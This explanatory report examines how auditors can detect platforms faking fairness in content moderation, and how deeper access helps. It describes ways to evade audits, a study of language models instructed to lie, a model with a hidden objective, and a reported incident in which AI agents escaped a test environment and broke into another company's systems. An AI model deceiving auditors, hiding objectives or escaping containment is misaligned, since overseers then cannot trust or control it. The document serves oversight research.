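Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on a standard dataset of personal incomes. They trained a simple model to predict who earned more than $50,000, and it made that prediction for women at only 24% of the rate for men. To reach the 80% pass mark, their simulated platform had to change 32% of the women's negative predictions to positive. When the auditor cross-checked 127 of its 750 queries, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

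The natural mismatch arose because the auditor inferred each person's sex from their first name, which was right 94.2% of the time. By the paper's formula, detection would be almost certain if the platform had altered 32% of all the answers. The detection figure was lower, at 70%, probably because the platform altered only some of the women's answers.

About 340 cross-checks made detection nearly certain, but the margin of error on the fairness estimate was then 57 percentage points. The auditor would know that the platform was cheating but have little idea how unfair its real system was. When the platform cheated more selectively, changing only the women's predictions that were already closest to positive, the detection rate with 127 cross-checks fell from 70% to 37%.

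The auditor must not rely on the platform's figure for how often the sources normally differ. In the example with 200 verdicts, a platform that altered 10% of its answers could claim that a 14% mismatch was normal, and the auditor would then see nothing unusual in 28 mismatches.

This method doesn't need the platform's cooperation if the auditor can lawfully collect public outputs, and the EU's rules on public data offer some protection for collecting them. But the tests used simulated platforms with simple models. The income test used a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a person, and a second test on criminal records used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The method could work less well on a chatbot, because random variation in its answers would raise the natural mismatch and hide more of the manipulation.

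### Keeping the right answers private

The auditor can collect cases with known correct answers and keep them secret, instead of finding a second source. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) give the example of a post that any unbiased moderation filter must allow. A company that changes real answers to look fair will usually make some of them less accurate, so the auditor counts the system's mistakes and becomes suspicious if there are more than a good system should make.

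The company must not know the correct answers the auditor is using. If it does, it can choose responses that are fair and accurate enough to pass the audit, so a public benchmark gives no protection. The company can also save a private set of test cases once the auditor submits it, so the auditor should treat those cases as public from then on.

The researchers tested this approach on census records, using models to predict who had a job, and on photographs of celebrities, using a small neural network to detect features such as a smile. They faked the answers with four published methods for making models fairer, applied only to the auditor's queries. The simulated platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the auditor's sample grew to 5,000, the gap a platform could hide fell to zero for smiles, but not in the other three tests.

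Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. Political claims are harder to judge, and even fact-checkers often disagree about the posts that users ask chatbots to check. An auditor would have to allow many mistakes on posts like these, and a company could hide its changes among them. The auditor could avoid this by using only settled claims, but would then miss any slant that appears only on disputed ones.

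This method works especially poorly with matched pairs. The researchers proved that it can't detect a platform that fakes fairness when the correct answers show no gap between the groups. In matched pairs, both sides have equal numbers of true and false claims, so a company can remove the gap without making its answers less accurate. An auditor can still use matched pairs to measure slant, but needs another way to check that the answers are genuine.

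### Hiding the test in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose an *oblivious audit*, in which the company doesn't know which of its answers the auditor will check. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of posts, say 1,000 by Republicans and 1,000 by Democrats. The company has its system judge all 2,000 and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the results, so it can't change them later. The auditor then picks 400 posts at random and looks up their verdicts by *private information retrieval*, a technique that lets someone read entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

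In the earlier example, the company changed two verdicts out of 400 to reduce a gap of 6 points to the limit of 5. In an oblivious audit, it would have to change ten of the 2,000 to do the same for the whole set. Both are 0.5% of the verdicts, but the random sample of 400 would still fail nearly half the time. If the company changed 60 verdicts, it would remove the gap entirely and pass about 95% of the time. But it would have altered 3% of its answers, and the chance that 50 canaries would reveal the changes would rise from 22% to 78%.

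The gains were mostly smaller in Godinot and colleagues' experiments, in which a company tried to hide half of its unfairness. These are the detection rates for three of the seven tests, with 50 canaries that each had an 80% chance of going unrecognised:

| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
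| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hate speech test is the closest to content moderation, and it had the worst result. The company could hide the gap by changing 26 of 36,450 answers, because the gap was less than one point and one group made up only 8% of the posts. These experiments used fairly simple models built from decision trees.

Retrieving one answer took about a millisecond from a database of 128 kilobytes and under four seconds from one of 8 gigabytes. The main burden is on the company, which has to judge the whole set and run the protocol. The researchers assume that a regulator can order it to do so, a power that journalists and campaign groups don't have. The protocol also doesn't guarantee that the company used its live system to produce the 2,000 verdicts, so the auditor still needs canaries.

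Cryptographic proofs could provide a stronger guarantee. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a company can prove something about a model without revealing the model, for instance that the company trained a decision tree fairly or that the model's decisions in use are fair. The proof would also have to cover the verdicts that users receive, or the company could prove that one model is fair and use another. These methods need the company's active cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the methods had yet to be adopted. The company could instead run the model on secure hardware, but the auditor would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

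### Switching systems afterwards and bribing auditors

A company can also behave well during the audit and switch systems afterwards. If the new system gives the same answers to the auditor's old queries, repeating them will not reveal the switch. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that when a company's models are flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing queries protects against this better than random sampling. Large modern models are often very flexible. The auditor should therefore hold back some queries and send them later from ordinary accounts.

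Auditors who pool their results also have to trust one another. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, which proposed the pooling scheme described earlier, also considers participants who secretly work for the company. In one simulation, a language model flagged comments about Muslims as toxic 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. Two dishonest participants among 22 could make the model appear fair by reporting made-up totals.

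As a defence, *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* has participants report in rounds, and each participant gives less weight to anyone whose new figures are inconsistent with the ones that person reported earlier. With this rule, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair, even when 49% of participants were dishonest. The tests used language models, unlike most work on fairwashing. But the tests were run on the assumption that the company couldn't recognise honest participants' queries, so the results don't show how to catch a company that can.

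### Gaps in TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces

Researchers have found large differences between official interfaces and live services, but mostly no evidence of deceit. Before the European elections of June 2024, Darius and several colleagues were collecting posts by about 400 political parties when some of TikTok's figures looked wrong (Darius, 2024, *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*). They used a scraper to compare the research interface with the public site. The interface reported far too few views and shares, and it combined comments and saved videos into one number.

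The team reported the errors to TikTok, which had repaired the interface by July. The errors look like a software fault. They had no obvious benefit for TikTok, and Darius suspected that the interface was using an outdated or incorrect database. But anyone who had used the figures to compare how much attention different parties received could have reached the wrong conclusion.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' paper on the two-source method cites this episode as evidence that fairwashing happens in practice. It also states that any mismatch between two sources that should be identical signals intentional manipulation. Darius's account supports neither claim. Comparing the sources can show that the official data are wrong, but an auditor needs other evidence to show that the company meant to deceive.

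A later test, reported in *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), is harder to interpret. It started with about 260,000 videos from volunteers' data, and the interface initially returned nothing for 70,239 of them. About 36% of those were no longer public. Others were missing apparently because of a bug. If a request for 100 videos included some that were no longer public, the interface could also leave out public ones.

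The researchers repeatedly tried to retrieve the original videos through the interface, but about one in eight were still missing despite being public. TikTok's documentation explained why videos by Canadian creators were missing, but not why advertisements and TikTok's own videos were, including one in which its chief executive responded to a bill that could ban the app in the United States. The researchers found no explanation for many other missing videos. TikTok agreed to meet them but had not publicly explained the gaps by the time they published.

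Some gaps result from deliberate policy. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran test accounts that followed election content and recorded more than 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok showed them in 2024 and 2025. They looked for the same posts in the research interfaces. Of the Instagram posts, 49% came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which Meta excluded from full research access for much of the study. Meta has since lowered the minimum to 100 followers, which would exclude about 2.5% of the Instagram posts.

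A company that publishes such a rule isn't deceiving anyone, but the rule can still distort an audit. If one party relies more on small accounts, researchers will miss more of its posts. Researchers who use the interface will also miss any video that TikTok removes before it appears there, which can take 48 hours. TikTok also requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available, so an auditor who studies wrongful removals would have to delete the evidence.

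Test accounts can reveal details that the official research interface leaves out. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 pieces of data sent to the browser but only 100 in Meta's research interface. Meta doesn't document the missing items, so the researchers had to infer from their names that they concern moderation decisions, limits on sharing and the availability of Community Notes.

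A mismatch found by an auditor is less likely to be an ordinary bug if it makes the company look better on the measure regulators are using and appears only for accounts the company knows belong to auditors. A quick repair doesn't show whether the mismatch was deliberate, since a company might respond the same way to an honest mistake and to being caught.

### Meta and the regulators' searches

The strongest evidence of intent comes from Meta's own documents, though they concern scam advertisements and not political slant. Reuters reviewed them for an investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity.

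Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in its ad library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the end, staff had gone four days without finding a scam in these searches. Japan did not introduce the verification rule, and Meta later used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

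Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. It also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in the past year. If the advertisements really disappeared for everyone, regulators and users saw the same system, so this was not fairwashing in the strict sense. But the searches no longer fairly represented the rest of the platform. If Meta carried 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' keywords found 300 of them, deleting those 300 would produce a clean search and leave 9,700 scams running.

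Comparing the library with the live platform would not have exposed this, because the deleted advertisements were missing from both. The regulators needed checks that Meta couldn't predict, such as frequently changed keywords or a random sample of all current advertisements reviewed by people. An audit of political slant carries a similar risk, since a company could correct its verdicts only on the claims that auditors usually test.

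## What queries leave hidden and what deeper access adds

Even if a platform answers every query honestly and treats the auditor like any other user, an auditor who sees only those answers can miss slant, or measure a gap accurately without learning its cause.

### Slant that honest answers don't reveal

A test covers only the subjects its designers thought to include. The copying error that blocked #AlAqsa on Instagram affected one hashtag, so an auditor could have sent thousands of sentences about Muslims without noticing it.

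Slant may also depend on a rare combination of conditions. Suppose a system handles 20 languages, 50 topics and 10 types of account, and is slanted in only one of the 10,000 combinations. If the auditor spreads queries evenly, slant shows on 1 query in 10,000, and the chance that 1,000 random queries all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

or about 90%. After 1,000 queries with no slanted verdict, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that slant affects fewer than about 3 queries in 1,000, a limit 30 times the true rate. It would take about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of hitting the slanted combination even once. A single hit would be hard to recognise, because a chatbot that changes 3% of its verdicts at random would produce about 900 stray changes in the same test. Yet on a platform that judges 50 million posts a day, a 1-in-10,000 slant would affect about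 5,000 posts daily.

Random queries are a poor way to find slant that is limited to one topic or language. If speakers of one language complain about one topic, an auditor will learn more from a few hundred matched pairs on that topic in that language than from 30,000 random queries. If someone has hidden the behaviour on purpose, even well-targeted queries may miss it. Theorists have shown that a developer can build a model whose concealed behaviour no feasible number of queries would reveal.

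Demotion is hard to test because a demoted post looks normal to its author. An auditor can compare the views that matched posts receive, but view counts vary widely. If posts average 100 views with a standard deviation of 150, the auditor needs about 390 posts on each side to detect a 30% demotion with 80% power. Even a clear difference could arise because readers scrolled past one side's posts.

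Queries also bypass the step at which a platform chooses what to check, so they can't reveal slant in that choice.

Two platforms with different faults can give identical verdicts. On one, annotators labelled a group's harmless posts as abusive, and the classifier learned their mistake. On the other, the classifier is fair, but the platform applies a stricter threshold to posts that many users report, and the group's opponents report its posts in large numbers. An auditor who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether a platform needs new labels or a different rule.

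### Testing what access, queries and computing are worth

Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access helps in their November 2026 paper, cited earlier for its result on fairness gaps. They varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could send, and how much computing the auditor could use. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and used the probe's size to represent computing. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's prediction or reply. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities, and then the *hidden layers*, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates on the way to its answer.

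| Task | Models audited | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate |
| Detect answers that the developer altered | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model |
| Detect lies by a language model | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model |

More queries and more computing improved estimates of the gap more than deeper access did. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap, sending more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has the information needed to estimate it.

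That result covers only the difference between the two groups' average predictions, which corresponds to the equal-outcomes standard. An auditor who wants to compare false positive rates also needs correct labels, which the researchers did not treat as a resource. They also drew the queries from the same distribution they used to measure the true gap, so the experiment can't show whether deeper access helps an auditor find slant that random queries rarely reach.

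Access mattered most for detecting altered answers. The simulated developer passed off the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's query. The researchers scored each probe by how often it would rank an altered answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. Probes given only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, which would leave an auditor with many false alarms. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

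Goyal and colleagues point out that faking several consistent layers would be harder for a developer than changing one verdict. But a company could instead run the auditor's queries through a different, fairer model and hand over that model's real hidden layers. The answers would then all match the queries, so this kind of detector would probably miss the deception.

The lie-detection task is the most relevant to chatbots that check facts. A reply counted as a lie if the system prompt told the model to deceive and the model then misjudged a statement it otherwise got right. An operator who edits a prompt to protect a politician does something similar. With 3,000 transcripts, the probes scored 0.90 on average with no hidden layers and 0.98 with one. With one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, they scored 0.92. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less.

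These probes had learned to recognise one kind of lie. When the researchers tried them on other kinds, such as a model that falsely denied knowing something, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and training on more transcripts often made the score worse. An auditor who trained a detector on crude instructions to lie could easily miss a subtler prompt.

The small classifiers in the first two tasks only loosely resemble a moderation system. The researchers trained them on randomly generated data, and each takes five numbers as input and has fewer than 900 adjustable parameters. A platform's system reads text and images in many languages, and it combines scores with thresholds, account histories and human reviewers. The finding about gaps should still apply to a platform's system because it follows from how averages work. The query counts probably won't, since 100 queries could give a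 fairly accurate estimate for these classifiers, while detecting a 3-point gap in the earlier calculation required 2,940 posts per side.

The finding that yes-or-no answers don't expose alterations should also hold for moderation models, since it agrees with the proof that a single source controlled by the platform can't reveal fairwashing. How much access to hidden layers would help in auditing a large moderation model is unknown.

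### A ladder of access

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the least an auditor should have. It provides concrete evidence about the system under audit and lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. They also say the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the company is honest and the auditor tests the product that people use. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more. The two positions are compatible, and how much more access an auditor needs depends on the question the audit is meant to answer.

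| Access | Question about slant that it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the system treat comparable posts differently, and by how much? |
| Scores | Does the classifier cause the gap, or does the threshold? |
| Policy and prompt history | Does a written rule or instruction favour one side, and since when? |
| Decision logs | Which posts did the platform select or demote, and at which step did the gap arise? |
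| Training data | Did the examples, or the labels people gave them, teach the model the slant? |
| Weights | Which unusual inputs make the model itself behave differently? |

Suppose independent raters find that a platform wrongly labels 6% of the true posts by a new regional party's candidates, but 2% of those by candidates from older parties. The classifier's scores are similar for both groups, so the classifier is probably not the cause. The policy history shows that in March the platform lowered its labeling threshold for accounts less than six months old, and most of the new party's candidates opened their accounts this year. The decision logs show that this rule produced most of the wrongful labels. The auditor has found the cause without seeing any training data or weights. People can still argue over whether this rule should count as slant, since it applies to everyone but mostly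 hurts one party.

If the scores had differed, the next step would be to examine the training data. Because the labelled tweets were public, Sap and colleagues could trace part of their classifiers' bias against African American English to annotators.

With the model's weights, an auditor could run unlimited queries in private and search directly for inputs that produce a large gap, which works better than random sampling for finding rare conditions. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data uncovered it, but a team with only API access did not. This was a single exercise, and since the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which one it needed.

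An auditor who must choose between the weights and the decision logs should usually take the logs, because the weights don't contain the thresholds, any exemptions for politicians or a record of which posts the platform checked. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues similarly in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many safety risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

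### Trade secrets, privacy and spammers

Companies resist deeper access, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and private information. The trade-secret argument is strongest for weights, because a competitor who obtained them would have the product. It is weaker for queries, though Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary API access to infer a model's design, extract its training data or copy its abilities. Companies that sell API access already accept that risk with paying customers, so they have little reason to refuse auditors the same access.

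Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could trade one resource for another. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer far more queries. The extra queries would be a fair substitute in an audit of the average gap between two parties, but a poor one if the auditor suspects the company is altering its answers.

Privacy is the best reason to restrict access to decision logs, which contain removed posts by private individuals. To protect privacy, auditors can work on the company's premises, use a random sample without names and publish only totals, although the text of a post may still identify its author. This concern hardly applies to the history of policies and prompts, which need not contain user data.

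Platforms worry that spammers will exploit what auditors reveal, especially thresholds. Secrecy slows spammers but doesn't stop them, because they can already post many versions of a message and see which survive. An auditor can also use the threshold without publishing it, or publish it after the platform has changed it, but readers must then trust the auditor on a number they can't check.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

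In late 2026 some AI developers gave outsiders much deeper access, mainly to study whether models behave dangerously or deceptively. The change followed an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

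Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic can still redact evidence from an evaluator's report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying this would protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and the report included a table of the important evidence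 METR could and could not discuss.

Another METR review that autumn had worse terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it cut nothing. The team with deeper access had probably seen more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A moderation auditor should expect the same trade-off, with readers seeing a smaller share of the evidence as the auditor sees more.

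OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November, with Apollo, METR and two other organisations, was narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

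Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users.

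Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on every request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

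Among the moderation investigations described earlier, BSR's review for Meta came closest to this kind of access, but it was a single commissioned review. The yearly auditors under the Digital Services Act don't have to look for slant. Article 40 of the Act lets researchers apply for specific data, but it doesn't let them question the engineers or follow an unexpected lead through the company's files.

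A platform would risk less by embedding auditors than an AI developer does. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and competitors could use that evidence. A competitor or spammer would gain little from knowing how often a platform wrongly removes each of two parties' posts, so the platform could redact its thresholds and still let the auditors publish those rates.

Such an agreement should let the auditors draw their own random sample and publish a list of refused requests, as Transluce plans to do. If the platform redacts the error rates, readers cannot judge a conclusion that its moderation is fair.
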